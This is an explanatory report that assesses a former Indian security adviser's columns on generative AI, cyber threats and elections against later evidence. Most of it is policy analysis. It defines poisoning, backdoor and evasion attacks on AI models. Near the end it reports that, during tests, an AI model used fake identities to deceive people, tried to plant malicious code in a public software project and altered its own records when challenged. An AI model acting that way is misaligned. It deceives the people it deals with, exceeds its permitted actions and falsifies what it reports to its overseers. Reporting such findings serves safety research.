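# M. K. Narayanan's columns on generative AI, security and democracy

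## Who is M. K. Narayanan, and what has he written about generative AI?

Mayankote Kelath Narayanan (born 1934) is a retired Indian intelligence officer. He ran the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, and later served as National Security Adviser to Prime Minister Manmohan Singh. He has long written opinion columns for The Hindu, a national English-language daily. In three columns published in October 2023, March 2024 and August 2024, he warns that generative AI threatens public trust, elections and the state. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022.

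### Career

Narayanan joined the Indian Police Service in 1955 and spent most of his career in intelligence. World Policy Conference's *Mayankote Narayanan* (2024), a speaker's biography, lists two terms as head of the Intelligence Bureau, from 1987 to 1990 and from 1991 to 1992. Between those terms, he chaired the government's Joint Intelligence Committee. Press accounts put the start of the first term a year or two later, but 1987 is the usual date.

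His appointment as National Security Adviser also has more than one date, because he took on the duties before he was fully appointed. His predecessor, J. N. Dixit, died in office on 3 January 2005. The next day Singh gave Narayanan the duties of the post "till further orders", according to domain-b's *M K Narayanan to handle NSA duties* (2005). The full appointment came on 25 January, only after India's ambassador in Washington had turned the job down, according to *Newsmaker*, Phadnis's profile in the newspaper Business Standard. Narayanan held the post until January 2010, then became Governor of West Bengal, a largely ceremonial role he left in mid-2014.

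Narayanan's years as Adviser matter most for the columns. He led India's security dialogues with the United States, China, Russia and others, and was Singh's special representative in the boundary talks with China, so it is not surprising that he sees a new technology as something states will fight over. He was also Adviser in November 2008, when gunmen attacked Mumbai. Phadnis calls the attack a "massive intelligence failure" that weakened Narayanan's hold on the security establishment. He offered to resign, but Singh asked him to stay. He had therefore been through a similar kind of disaster when he wrote in October 2023 about Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack.

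Phadnis describes Narayanan as a man who wanted reports from every intelligence agency in the country and interpreted even routine material himself. Friends called him "Ed", after J. Edgar Hoover of the FBI. His biographies list no technical work on AI, but he brings to the subject long practice in asking what an enemy could do.

After public office he went into business. World Policy Conference's *Mayankote Kelath Narayanan* (2021) lists him as Executive Chairman of CyQureX, a UK-US cyber security joint venture. LittleSis' *CyQureX*, an entry in a database of corporate connections, lists its parent companies as the Hinduja Group, a large conglomerate, and NJK Holding. CyQureX started in 2017 and sells "software defined perimeter" systems, which hide a client's servers from anyone on the network whose identity and device have not been verified. In July 2020 the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra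 announced a partnership with CyQureX. In Tech Mahindra's press release, Narayanan said he hoped the alliance would use AI and blockchain to build platforms "to protect businesses, critical infrastructure and government".

So for some time he had a professional connection to the cyber security business and a commercial reason to want people to take digital threats seriously. The post had apparently ended before the columns began. His author's note in October 2023 describes him as "formerly" executive chairman, and World Policy Conference's *Mayankote Kelath Narayanan* (2023), written for a meeting that November, does not mention the company. Whether he kept a financial interest is unclear. The connection is a reason to treat his calls for more spending on cyber defence with some care. It explains little of what the columns say, because much of what he fears in them (a public that no longer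 believes anything, mass unemployment, a few countries owning the world's AI) could not be fixed by a network security product.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

The Indian magazine Frontline reported in early 2023 that ChatGPT had gained a million users in five days and served 100 million within two months. Many people became alarmed about AI around that time, but Narayanan's alarm began earlier.

In November 2019 he spoke on digital threats at a conclave of the Synergia Foundation, an Indian think tank. Synergia Foundation's *Future of Security* (2019) summarizes the talk, so some of the wording may not be his. He said he was no "prophet of doom" but warned of several dangers. Cyberattacks were moving from office computers to the systems that run physical equipment. Terrorists were planning and directing attacks over the dark net, the part of the internet that hides its users' identities. AI-assisted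 weapons could upset the balance of power, and the United States, China and Russia were racing for the advantage. He did not think AI would solve these problems for defenders, since badly designed AI could cause many more. He also worried that someone could program AI to filter people by race or religion and then act on the result.

One remark from 2019 comes very close to the later columns. He said computers would soon create hyper-realistic images, which would make "veracity of truth itself a scarce resource". According to the summary, he expected this from quantum computers, experimental machines that he also expected to break the codes protecting critical systems. He was roughly right about the consequence, but it did not take a quantum computer. Neural networks on ordinary chips produced deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show something that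 did not happen, and these were already circulating in 2019.

Narayanan also called for stronger Indian cyber defences at a seminar in West Bengal on cyber-terrorism and the economy. According to Mali's undated news report, *M.K. Narayanan*, he placed India among the five countries hit hardest by complex cyberattacks. He argued that once malicious code reaches the open market, hackers anywhere can buy and adapt it. He wanted India to build "both defensive and offensive capabilities", and he called quantum computing a demonic threat. He also said that the use of Aadhaar cards, issued under India's biometric identity scheme, was "becoming ubiquitous", which suggests a date well before ChatGPT. The report does not mention generative AI.

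Much of Narayanan's first AI column therefore repeats ideas he held before generative AI appeared. He had already written about connected systems that nobody fully understands, shadowy non-state groups, an arms race and the value of data. In 2019 he treated that value as a reason to secure data. By 2023 he was writing about "digital colonialism", in which poorer countries export raw data and buy back the finished products.

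In the earlier talks, attackers mostly break into machines. In the columns on generative AI, they also use convincing words and familiar voices to change what people believe. Narayanan calls this "cognitive warfare", the attempt to change how a population thinks and behaves without its noticing. Fake images were one item on a long list in 2019, but by 2023 the loss of trust was close to the centre of the argument. About half of the 2023 column is also about artificial general intelligence, which does not appear in the 2019 summary.

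### The terms he uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that equals or exceeds human ability across most tasks. Narayanan defines it in nearly the same way, as AI "equal and or superior to human intelligence", and in an October 2023 column he places it in the near future. Later in that column, however, he says AGI can flood a country with fake content and imitate known voices, which generative AI could already do in 2023 without matching people at most other things. He also writes of what AGI "seems" to do "today". Readers of his columns therefore have to work out each time whether he means a future machine or the tools people already had.

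Those tools rely largely on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and this lets them write and answer questions. Schneier on Security's *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (2024) describes such models as the technology behind modern chatbots and explains that people, who had always had to learn the computer's language, could now type to it in their own. That convenience is also the security problem, because someone who wants a thousand plausible false messages can ask for them in a sentence.

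Disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. Misinformation is false information that people spread without that intent, for example by forwarding a fake video they believe is real. The same video can be both, depending on whether the person sharing it means to deceive.

### The three columns

"The explosion of digital uncertainty" appeared on 19 October 2023. Narayanan was responding to the excitement over generative AI and to a new Indian government report on its opportunities, and he ended by discussing the Hamas attack on Israel twelve days earlier. He mainly argues that few people understand the digital systems their lives now run on, that AI is turning this ignorance into "radical uncertainty", and that AGI will be more dangerous than anything people have yet faced. The column uses the phrase "generative artificial intelligence" once, in the opening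 sentence, and does not mention ChatGPT.

"Many elections, AI's dark dimension" followed on 18 March 2024, two days after India's Election Commission announced the dates of that year's general election. Many other countries were also voting that year. Narayanan argues in the column that generative AI could mislead voters and damage confidence in elections. He mentions ChatGPT only in passing, alongside Gemini and Copilot, the rival assistants from Google and Microsoft.

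The third column, "Disinformation, AI and 'cyber chakravyuh'", came out on 13 August 2024, just after the Paris Olympics and a few weeks after a faulty software update crashed Windows computers around the world. According to Drishti IAS's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence*, a study note on the column, Narayanan called for more vigilance and coordinated global action against AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks, and drew attention to online fraud against ordinary people. A chakravyuh is a battle formation in the Sanskrit epic the Mahabharata. The young warrior Abhimanyu can fight his way into it but does not know the way out. Gokulam Seek IAS's *Disinformation, AI and ‘cyber chakravyuh’* interprets the image as a digital trap of many interlocking threats.

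In these columns, Narayanan writes about what hostile states, terrorists and swindlers might do with generative AI, and what happens to a country when they do. He does not review ChatGPT or any other product, describe trying a chatbot, or compare models.

Searches found no other columns by him on AI from early 2023, 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none exist, because search engines index The Hindu's site poorly and he has written for the paper for a long time.

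### Readers and texts

Every year very large numbers of Indians prepare for the Civil Services Examination of the Union Public Service Commission (UPSC), which recruits the country's senior administrators, diplomats and police officers, and many of them read The Hindu as a set text. Coaching institutes condense its opinion pieces into notes for them. Gokulam Seek IAS files the August 2024 column under General Studies Paper 3, on internal security. Next IAS lists it under cyber security and the challenges of emerging technologies in the same paper, and Dhyeya IAS's *Disinformation, AI, and the ‘Cyber Chakravyuh’* (2024) is a video lesson from the day the column appeared. Drishti IAS ends its note with a practice question on the weak points of India's cyber security.

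The first column got similar treatment in Rufus Online's *Exponential Explosion of Digital Uncertainty* (2023), a blog post published the same day in a series called "Acing the Editorial". It recommends Narayanan to "UPSC Aspirants" for his insights into politics, cyber security and governance. Some of these readers will join the service he entered in 1955. It is unclear how much of his view of AI they will retain, but few newspaper columnists who write about AI have readers with such a practical reason to memorise their arguments.

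The coaching sites' notes show who reads Narayanan, but they are poor evidence of what he wrote. The sites tend to call his signed opinion pieces "editorials", which suggests that they give the newspaper's settled view. They also mix in their own material. Only the opening of the Drishti IAS page deals with the column. The rest, including a figure of 79 million phishing attacks on India in 2023 and a proposed "Cyber Warrior Initiative", is the institute's, though a hurried student could easily credit it to Narayanan.

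The Rufus Online post also drops Narayanan's hedges. In October 2023 he wrote that Hamas had "possibly" exploited Israel's reliance on AI, and that "some experts" attributed the intelligence failure to it. According to the post, Narayanan himself said, "quoting sources", that the failure happened because of overindulgence in AI. This small change turns other people's speculation into a finding by a former intelligence chief.

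The full text of the October 2023 column is available in *The Explosion of Digital Uncertainty*, a republication by the Dukakis Institute. The lines that the blogger copied out on the day match it closely, apart from American spellings and some trimming, so it is a sound basis for quoting Narayanan. A search for the August 2024 column's title found only coaching summaries, not the newspaper's own text. The summaries agree on the broad points. For instance, Vajiram IAS also lists the Olympics as an expected target for attackers, and both Next IAS and Dhyeya IAS report that the Games passed without a major incident. This agreement is enough to establish what the column was about, but not to quote Narayanan or rely on a fine point of his reasoning.

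## Why does he call AI a new kind of security threat, and what response does he propose?

Narayanan makes most of his case in the October 2023 column. In the version the Dukakis Institute republished, he writes that nobody has seen a threat like this "in past decades, if not centuries". He moves from computer networks to psychology to the balance of power in about a thousand words, and leaves several of the links between them unexplained.

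### From fragile systems to manipulated minds

Narayanan starts with infrastructure. Modern economies run on layers of machine intelligence, human-written software and unreliable hardware, connected through protocols that few people see. Hardly anyone understands how the layers fit together, and "complexity of this kind begets vulnerabilities". Most security engineers would agree. When two components come from different makers, each maker has to guess how the other's component will behave, and attackers look for wrong guesses.

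Next he argues that companies keep more and more of their value inside these systems. He cites an estimate, without a source, that intangible assets make up over half the market value of the top 500 companies, and concludes that those companies are "deeply vulnerable". The estimate doesn't establish this, because intangible assets include not only customer data, which a thief can copy, but also patents and brands, which nobody can acquire by stealing a file. His point about cloud storage and sensors is stronger, since they do give attackers more to reach. He gives no figures to support his claim that the risk then rises "in geometrical progression".

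Narayanan also warns of cognitive warfare, which he ranks with war at sea, in the air and in space. Those who wage it try to destabilise governments, manipulate the news media and change how a population behaves. AI strengthens them because people now depend on digital networks for so much of their thinking. Governments already spend heavily to counter false information, but he doubts this will be enough. He calls the result "radical uncertainty" without defining the phrase, which economists use when nobody can sensibly put odds on what will happen.

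Narayanan does not explain how the danger in the first step leads to the danger in the third. Flaws in software do not explain why people believe false things, and a country with secure networks could still have a deceived public. The Indian military writers Sharma, Prakash and Patil (2026) have since suggested a connection. In a paper for the United Service Institution of India, they argue that cyber campaigns increasingly begin by manipulating people and only later use malicious code. On this view, spreading disinformation, tricking staff and breaking into the network are successive phases of one operation.

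### How new is cognitive warfare?

Narayanan describes cognitive warfare as "the art of using technological tools to alter the cognition of human targets". He names no source, but the wording is very close to a definition that *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) quotes from François du Cluzel, a French officer and early advocate of the idea. Du Cluzel says cognitive warfare tries to change how people reason, whereas psychological warfare tries to change what they think. The paper questions whether this distinction is valid or useful.

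The distinction is one of the main reasons for calling cognitive warfare new. Narayanan does not use it, and most of what he lists (manipulated news, institutions that lose public trust) could be described as ordinary propaganda. The review also finds no agreement on what the term means, or on whether the human mind is a separate domain of war. Narayanan takes one side of this dispute when he writes that cognitive warfare "truly ranks alongside" the other domains. *Cognitive Warfare*, a brief from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, notes that Spain and Poland share this view and formally count it as a sixth domain.

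The brief also gives the history that Narayanan leaves out, from the *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on statecraft, to First World War posters and Cold War broadcasts. In 1920 the British military historian J. F. C. Fuller predicted that attacks on the enemy's mind would replace physical combat. MP-IDSA concludes that digital technology and AI have allowed an old practice to evolve, which is a more modest claim than Narayanan's and easier to defend.

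These campaigns also do not always change people's minds, though Narayanan tends to write as if they do. Taiwan has faced constant pressure from China, yet Small Wars Journal reports that Taiwanese researchers found the Chinese efforts not very effective.

### AGI and the balance of power

Narayanan's argument ends with artificial general intelligence, which he expects "sooner rather than later" and compares to the Industrial Revolution. He thinks a few places will own the most powerful systems and gain power over everyone else. This is what he means by digital colonialism, the trade of raw data for finished products, and he sees "eerie similarities to the old East India Company syndrome" in it.

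The East India Company was an English trading corporation that came to rule much of India. Under British rule, India exported raw cotton and bought back British cloth, so an Indian reader will see the parallel at once. But unlike exported cotton, data stays in India even when copies leave the country. India would lack the chips and engineers to use the data, and he mentions neither. The comparison works better as a warning about dependence, since a country that relies on a foreign company for an essential service has little leverage when the company changes its terms. That was already true of search engines and social networks, so the warning does not depend on AGI.

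He also suggests that the world may be at an "Oppenheimer Moment". J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later opposed the hydrogen bomb. Narayanan uses the phrase to describe a point at which scientists have created a power they do not fully understand and a "new kind of arms race" has begun. The analogy is loose, because the physicists of 1945 could calculate roughly what their bomb would do, while Narayanan's complaint is that nobody can predict what AI will do.

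Some of what he fears from AGI, such as the imitation of known voices, was already happening without it. Microsoft (2024) describes a film that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels promoted in the summer of 2023, before his column appeared. The film disparaged the leaders of the International Olympic Committee and used an AI-generated imitation of Tom Cruise's voice for its narration.

This overlap with existing tools makes his forecast hard to test, because any misuse of ordinary generative AI can seem to confirm it. It could also lead readers to think voice fraud is a future problem. Other claims do concern AGI as he defines it, such as the claim that systems will outperform people at most valuable work and cause mass job losses. He also predicts "social anarchy", but his only evidence is disorder in cities near the centre of the technology industry, and he does not explain how AI contributed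 to it.

### Did Hamas fool Israel's AI?

In the column's only detailed example, Narayanan cites experts who claim that Hamas exploited Israel's reliance on AI on 7 October 2023. Hamas supposedly hid its intentions by distorting the information that flowed into Israeli AI systems. Narayanan names neither the experts nor the systems, and outsiders could know very little so soon after the attack.

The published summaries of Israel's own inquiries do not attribute the failure to false data in an AI system. The military released its summaries in February 2025, and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, released its findings the following month. The military found that senior officers had believed for years that Hamas wanted calm and could manage only limited raids. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion well before the attack, but officers judged it unrealistic.

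Narayanan is right that Hamas deceived Israel, but it mainly deceived people, who had its attack plan and did not believe it. Israel also depended heavily on cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza fence, and Hamas disabled many of them at the start of the attack. This supports a weaker version of his lesson, that it is risky to trust technology too much, but it shows little about AI.

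### Attacks on AI or attacks by AI?

In March 2024 Narayanan turned to a more technical danger, but he mistakenly described poisoning, backdoors and evasion as capabilities that AI systems develop. These are standard terms for attacks on AI systems, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies them that way in its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

An attacker poisons a model by interfering with its training, for example by corrupting the data, so that the model learns the wrong thing. A backdoor is a hidden flaw, often the result of poisoning, that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Evasion happens after training, when someone alters an input so that a working model produces the wrong output.

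The mistake affects what a government should do. Attackers use these techniques against AI systems, so the people who build and run the systems need to protect their training data and test for tampering. Restraining the systems would make sense if they had developed these abilities by themselves. Oddly, Narayanan had this right five months earlier, when he described Hamas as the attacker and Israel's AI as the target in his account of 7 October. Had it happened that way, it would have been something like evasion, or poisoning if the false data had reached the training stage.

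### A quiet Olympics and a global outage

The August 2024 column, known mainly from coaching notes, deals more with conventional cyberattacks. Security experts had feared a new kind of digital attack on the Paris Olympics. The Games passed quietly, but Narayanan argues that nobody should relax.

The fear was reasonable. The Star's *Paris Olympics' cyber team braces for onslaught from hackers* (2024) recalls that hackers crippled online ticketing at the 2018 Winter Games in South Korea and cut the stadium's WiFi during the opening ceremony. The United States later blamed Russian intelligence officers. NEXT IAS's *Disinformation, AI, and the Digital Battlefield* (2024) credits the calm in Paris to the security experts' vigilance. That may be right, but the Games would also have been calm if the experts had overestimated the danger. If both an attack and its absence are taken as evidence for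 vigilance, no outcome could count against the warning.

The outage of 19 July 2024 is better evidence for his argument. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Windows machines, and it affected over 8.5 million computers, according to a World Economic Forum news round-up (Joshi, 2024). The coaching notes wrongly attribute the outage to a glitch in a Microsoft Windows update, and Vajiram IAS misdates it to June. But they agree that Narayanan saw the accident, which disrupted flights and stock exchanges, as a preview of what a massive cyberattack could do.

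The CrowdStrike outage is a partly convincing preview of an attack. One supplier's mistake stopped machines across the world within hours, which is what he had in mind in 2023 when he wrote about layers nobody fully understands. But CrowdStrike knew what it had sent and withdrew the file in under two hours. An attacker would first have to get inside such a company, but could then hide, destroy data and strike again. The accident also involved no AI, so it supports his point about complexity but not his point about AI.

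The older attacks in the notes didn't need generative AI either. Dhyeya IAS and NEXT IAS both list WannaCry, which locked over 230,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017, along with Petya, Shamoon and Stuxnet. Both institutes also claim that Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, "physically degraded" more than 200,000 computers. It infected roughly that many, but the physical damage was to nearly 1,000 centrifuges, the figure Gokulam Seek IAS gives. The shared wording suggests that the error came from the column, though one institute may have copied the other.

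### New in kind, or only faster?

By late 2026 there was evidence of this threat. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, describes how these attacks work. Attackers take software that uses AI agents to test an organisation's defences by breaking in, and run it on cheap open models. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failure.

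Yet the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that the software didn't let a typical attacker do anything they couldn't do before. The agents are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. Good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar argument three weeks earlier. In Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, he says the risk is growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

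For hacking, the evidence mostly contradicts Narayanan's claim that the threat is without precedent. But it supports his first step, since the weaknesses already existed in systems that their owners did not properly understand. A large enough change in speed can also matter as much as a new technique, because many organisations had tacitly relied on attackers not having time to look. According to the NCSC, a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

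The finding of "nothing new" may also not hold for long. A week after that report, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test had no planted flaw, so the models presumably had to find their own way in. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, which was about the tools attackers were using in the autumn, not what the best models can do in a test. Attackers may well get such models later. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

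Narayanan gives a better reason for calling the threat new in one sentence, which he does not develop. He writes that AGI systems could make "unpredictable and uncontrollable" decisions, with harmful results that nobody intended. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

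The Indian politician Manish Tewari writes in a newspaper column, *Agentic AI* (2026), that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had used several fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. When challenged, the model altered its earlier records and considered taking another identity.

"Unpredictable" is a fair word for this, but "uncontrollable" goes further than the evidence, since all of these cases arose during tests. Still, the techniques were old but the attacker was not a person, which is a real change. Narayanan's column hardly prepares a reader for this change, because the attackers he describes are people using technology against other people.

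### What he wants done

Narayanan writes far less about remedies than about dangers. In October 2023 he raises the idea of "reining in, or even halting" the most advanced forms of AGI, and of ending unfettered experiments with them. He concedes that this "may not be easy". He does not say who would do it, which systems it would cover, or how one country could check that another had stopped. If his own arms-race argument is right, checking would be hard, because a government that expects AGI to shift the balance of power has a reason to carry on while others pause. He also uses the term "AGI" loosely, so a halt could mean switching off chatbots that people already use or banning a machine that did not yet exist.

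He also proposes "more intimate collaboration between states and the technology sector", though he qualifies this with "perhaps" and "easier said than done". He could mean that governments should supervise AI companies more closely, or that the companies should share more with security agencies, which is a different policy. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his comparison to the East India Company, which traded under a royal charter and was so dangerous to India partly because of its closeness to the British state.

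The March 2024 column also calls for India to adopt AI carefully. This is in tension with his fear of digital colonialism, since a country that is slow to build its own systems will probably have to buy them from abroad. One possible answer is that India should build quickly and deploy slowly, but he does not develop this idea. According to Dinamani's *எச்சரிக்கிறது நுண்ணறிவு!* (2026), an editorial in a Tamil daily, India's IT ministry announced in September 2026 that there was no need to slow the country's AI efforts.

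In August 2024 he called for vigilance, greater public awareness and coordinated action, particularly among democracies. His most specific proposal, according to notes from Dhyeya IAS and Gokulam Seek IAS, is that companies appoint a chief information security officer or a similar adviser. This is sensible, though many large firms already had one, and it would suit sellers of security products such as CyQureX, which he once chaired. Dhyeya IAS also recommends cyber insurance and closer cooperation with Japan, but these are probably the institute's own additions, since the other notes do not mention them.

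Narayanan's call for vigilance gives a ministry or a company much less to act on than some other advice does. A newspaper column leaves little room for policy detail, but other Indian columnists have offered more. *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) restates three proposals from an earlier article: independent checks on AI systems, tiered rules on who can have access, and mandatory reporting of incidents. A ministry could start drafting from that list, and anyone could check a year later whether it had. The NCSC's December advice to IT teams, to expose less to the internet and to patch flaws within hours, is just as easy to check.

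## How does he say generative AI harms public trust and elections, and has it?

In his October 2023 column, Narayanan worries about fake content and imitated voices mainly because they would damage trust. He warns in the Dukakis Institute text that people would stop believing what is "said, read, or heard", and that this could overturn "the trust pyramid with catastrophic consequences". He does not explain the pyramid. Presumably he means that citizens rely on newspapers, courts and election officials to tell them what happened, and that public life stops working if citizens stop relying on them.

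Narayanan argues that generative AI makes convincing fakes cheap to produce, so more falsehoods circulate. Voters who cannot tell what is real then begin to doubt everything, he says, and institutions that depend on public trust lose their authority.

Deception and general distrust are in tension, because a fake sways only voters who believe it, and voters who doubt everything are hard to sway. Both can happen in one country, to different people or at different times, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

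### Truth decay and late corrections

Narayanan calls the outcome "truth decay". He puts the phrase in quotation marks but doesn't name a source. It is the title of a 2018 report by Jennifer Kavanagh and Michael Rich of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They used it to describe four trends in American public life: more disagreement about facts, a blurred line between fact and opinion, a growing volume of opinion, and falling trust in formerly respected sources of information. They blamed human bias, changes in the media, overstretched schools and political polarisation.

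Narayanan is therefore adding generative AI as a cause of a process that RAND thought was well under way nearly five years before ChatGPT, which makes AI's share hard to measure. Where trust was already falling, it would probably have kept falling after 2022 even without deepfakes.

He returned to the subject in August 2024. According to 99Notes' *The Hindu Editorial Analysis* (2024), a coaching summary, he cited the disinformation before Taiwan's election that January and argued that deepfakes do their damage before the truth comes out. Dhyeya IAS adds that the fake posts and videos were attributed to China. But the candidate Beijing most opposed won the election.

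Slovakia is a better example of late correction. Two days before its 2023 election, a fake recording of the pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, Simon and Altay (2025) doubt that the recording decided the result. Many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, which would explain why the clip spread and why the pro-Russian candidate won.

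### Wrong answers, Google and a Pew survey

In March 2024 Narayanan gave another reason for caution, which applies even when nobody means harm. Chatbots "hallucinate", meaning they state false things as fluently as true ones. He also mentioned a recent controversy over Google, presumably the one in which Gemini told a user that some experts had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. A minister accused Google of breaking Indian law, and Google replied that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics. This is an odd example of hallucination, since some experts had said so and the dispute was about what a chatbot should repeat about a politician.

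He could have cited a stronger case. Three weeks before the column, Fortune (2024) reported on a test by AI experts and American election officials in which popular chatbots, including Gemini, gave voters false information about how to vote. Google evidently saw the risk too, since it said six days before the column appeared that it would restrict Gemini's answers about the Indian election.

More than two years later, the problem has shrunk but not gone away. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a think tank that tracks disinformation, tested chatbots on questions about the American midterm elections. It rated 29% of the answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and judged that 12% could mislead someone enough to affect their ability to vote. One chatbot, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

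Chatbots did better against deliberate falsehoods, debunking false narratives about three-quarters of the time in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Caulfield, an expert NPR interviewed, said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine.

Chatbots' scores depend heavily on what testers count as failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed.

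These results support Narayanan's advice not to rely on AI for voting information. They don't show how many people followed a wrong answer, or whether anyone missed a vote because of one.

The March column also cites a Pew survey on Indian support for authoritarian rule. In early 2023 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 24 countries to rate several ways of governing. In India 67% said it would be good to have a strong leader who could make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts, and 72% said military rule would be good. Narayanan is right that these figures are high, but respondents rated each system separately, so someone could approve of both a strong leader and elected representatives.

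The survey also provides no evidence about AI's effects, because Pew found 55% of Indians in favour of a strong leader in 2017, before generative AI could have influenced them. At most, the figures suggest that fewer Indians than one might hope would defend democracy if something else threatened it.

### What did he predict for 2024?

In March 2024, Narayanan predicted that disinformation would "overwhelm the electorate" in that year's elections. He also wrote that the people using AI had not had time to refine it, and that the larger effect might come at the next elections.

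The two forecasts are consistent if the first is about the volume of falsehood and the second about its effect on votes. But "overwhelm" is a strong word for something that has little effect on voters. The second forecast also makes the first hard to disprove, because he could explain a quiet 2024 by saying that the users of AI needed more time.

The first forecast has a deadline, so it is fairly easy to test. It would be wrong if AI fakes were a small part of what voters saw. Ordinary disinformation could still have overwhelmed voters, but Narayanan would then have named the wrong cause. The second forecast is only a "might", with no date. India's next general election is not due until 2029, but the forecast would look weak if other countries' next elections were about as quiet as 2024 despite much better AI tools.

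Simon and Altay quote a group of experts who met through 2024 and admitted at their last call that they, like Narayanan, had all expected AI to play a bigger role.

### What did Indian voters see?

The best figure for India comes from WhatsApp, where much of the country's political content circulates privately. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard analysed two million messages and identified 1,858 that had gone viral. Simon and Altay report that fewer than two dozen of these, about 1%, contained AI-generated content. The messages came from one state, Uttar Pradesh, and mostly from before the campaign, so the figure is not a national estimate for polling season. It also excludes any fakes good enough to pass as real.

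The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which a coalition of Indian fact-checkers set up that March, asked the public to forward suspicious audio and video over WhatsApp. Raina (2024), who heads the unit, writes in *Year of elections* that the election brought many lessons for people who monitor AI-made misinformation. A tipline is good for catching individual fakes quickly, but it cannot show how common they are, because people send in only what they already suspect.

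Fake videos in which the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh appeared to criticise Modi drew hundreds of thousands of views. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, mentions such fake celebrity videos. It also reports that Meta approved 14 AI-generated election advertisements, some of which called for violence against Muslims. Campaigners had submitted the advertisements to test Meta's checks and withdrew them before anyone saw them, so the episode is evidence of poor moderation but not of public exposure.

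One of the most damaging fakes was made with ordinary video editing, without AI. Someone altered a speech by the home minister, Amit Shah, so that he seemed to promise an end to quotas for disadvantaged castes, a major campaign issue.

The best-documented case of foreign interference with AI was small. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts run by STOIC, an Israeli political marketing company, which had used OpenAI's models to write comments criticising Modi's party and praising the opposition Congress party. OpenAI said it disrupted the Indian activity within 24 hours of its start and found no sign that the wider operation had gained a meaningful audience from its use of AI. These findings should be treated with some caution because OpenAI was assessing misuse of its own product, but it also had the best view of the accounts.

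Parties spent most of their AI money on uses they were open about. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Indian Election* puts spending on authorised AI content at about $50 million. An AI-generated video showed Muthuvel Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, addressing a party conference. Campaigns also used AI to translate speeches into India's many languages. Spending on this scale doesn't suggest that parties lacked time to learn the tools, which they mostly used for purposes other than those Narayanan feared.

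*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of India and Taiwan, also found that people who fight disinformation there had expected deceptive deepfakes of candidates but saw relatively few. They saw a much wider range of other uses, such as flattering or comic portraits and, in Taiwan, videos with AI-generated newsreaders. This gives Narayanan some support, because counting only deepfakes would miss much of what propagandists do with AI.

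Official rules came only after voting had begun on 19 April. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Election Commission told parties on 6 May to remove deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. The instruction had no statutory force.

### Was it different elsewhere, or later?

Other countries' figures for 2024 are also low. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found AI in about 6% of the election misinformation it tracked. False captions and genuine pictures used out of context were far more common. Simon and Altay, who collect these figures, think people who want false stories can already get plenty of them, and that people don't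 have the attention for many more.

If Simon and Altay are right, Narayanan's second forecast is doubtful. He assumed that lack of time was the obstacle, so better fakes should do more harm at the next election. On their account, better fakes would face the same limits as the old ones.

Canada's April 2025 election was an early test. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), researchers ran a detector over images from nearly 188,000 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and classed 5.86% of the election-related images as deepfakes. Most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones drew only 0.12% of views on X.

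One election can't settle whether generative AI does harm. Linzer and Harper (2025) agree in *Countdown to the Midterms* that 2024 brought no catastrophe, but warn against mistaking this for stability. Defences that people built may also explain some of the calm, and a fake aimed at one close local contest would hardly show up in a national average.

### Can a chatbot change a voter's mind?

Exposure figures measure what circulates. Researchers have also run experiments to test whether AI can persuade people once it has their attention, and those results are much more favourable to Narayanan.

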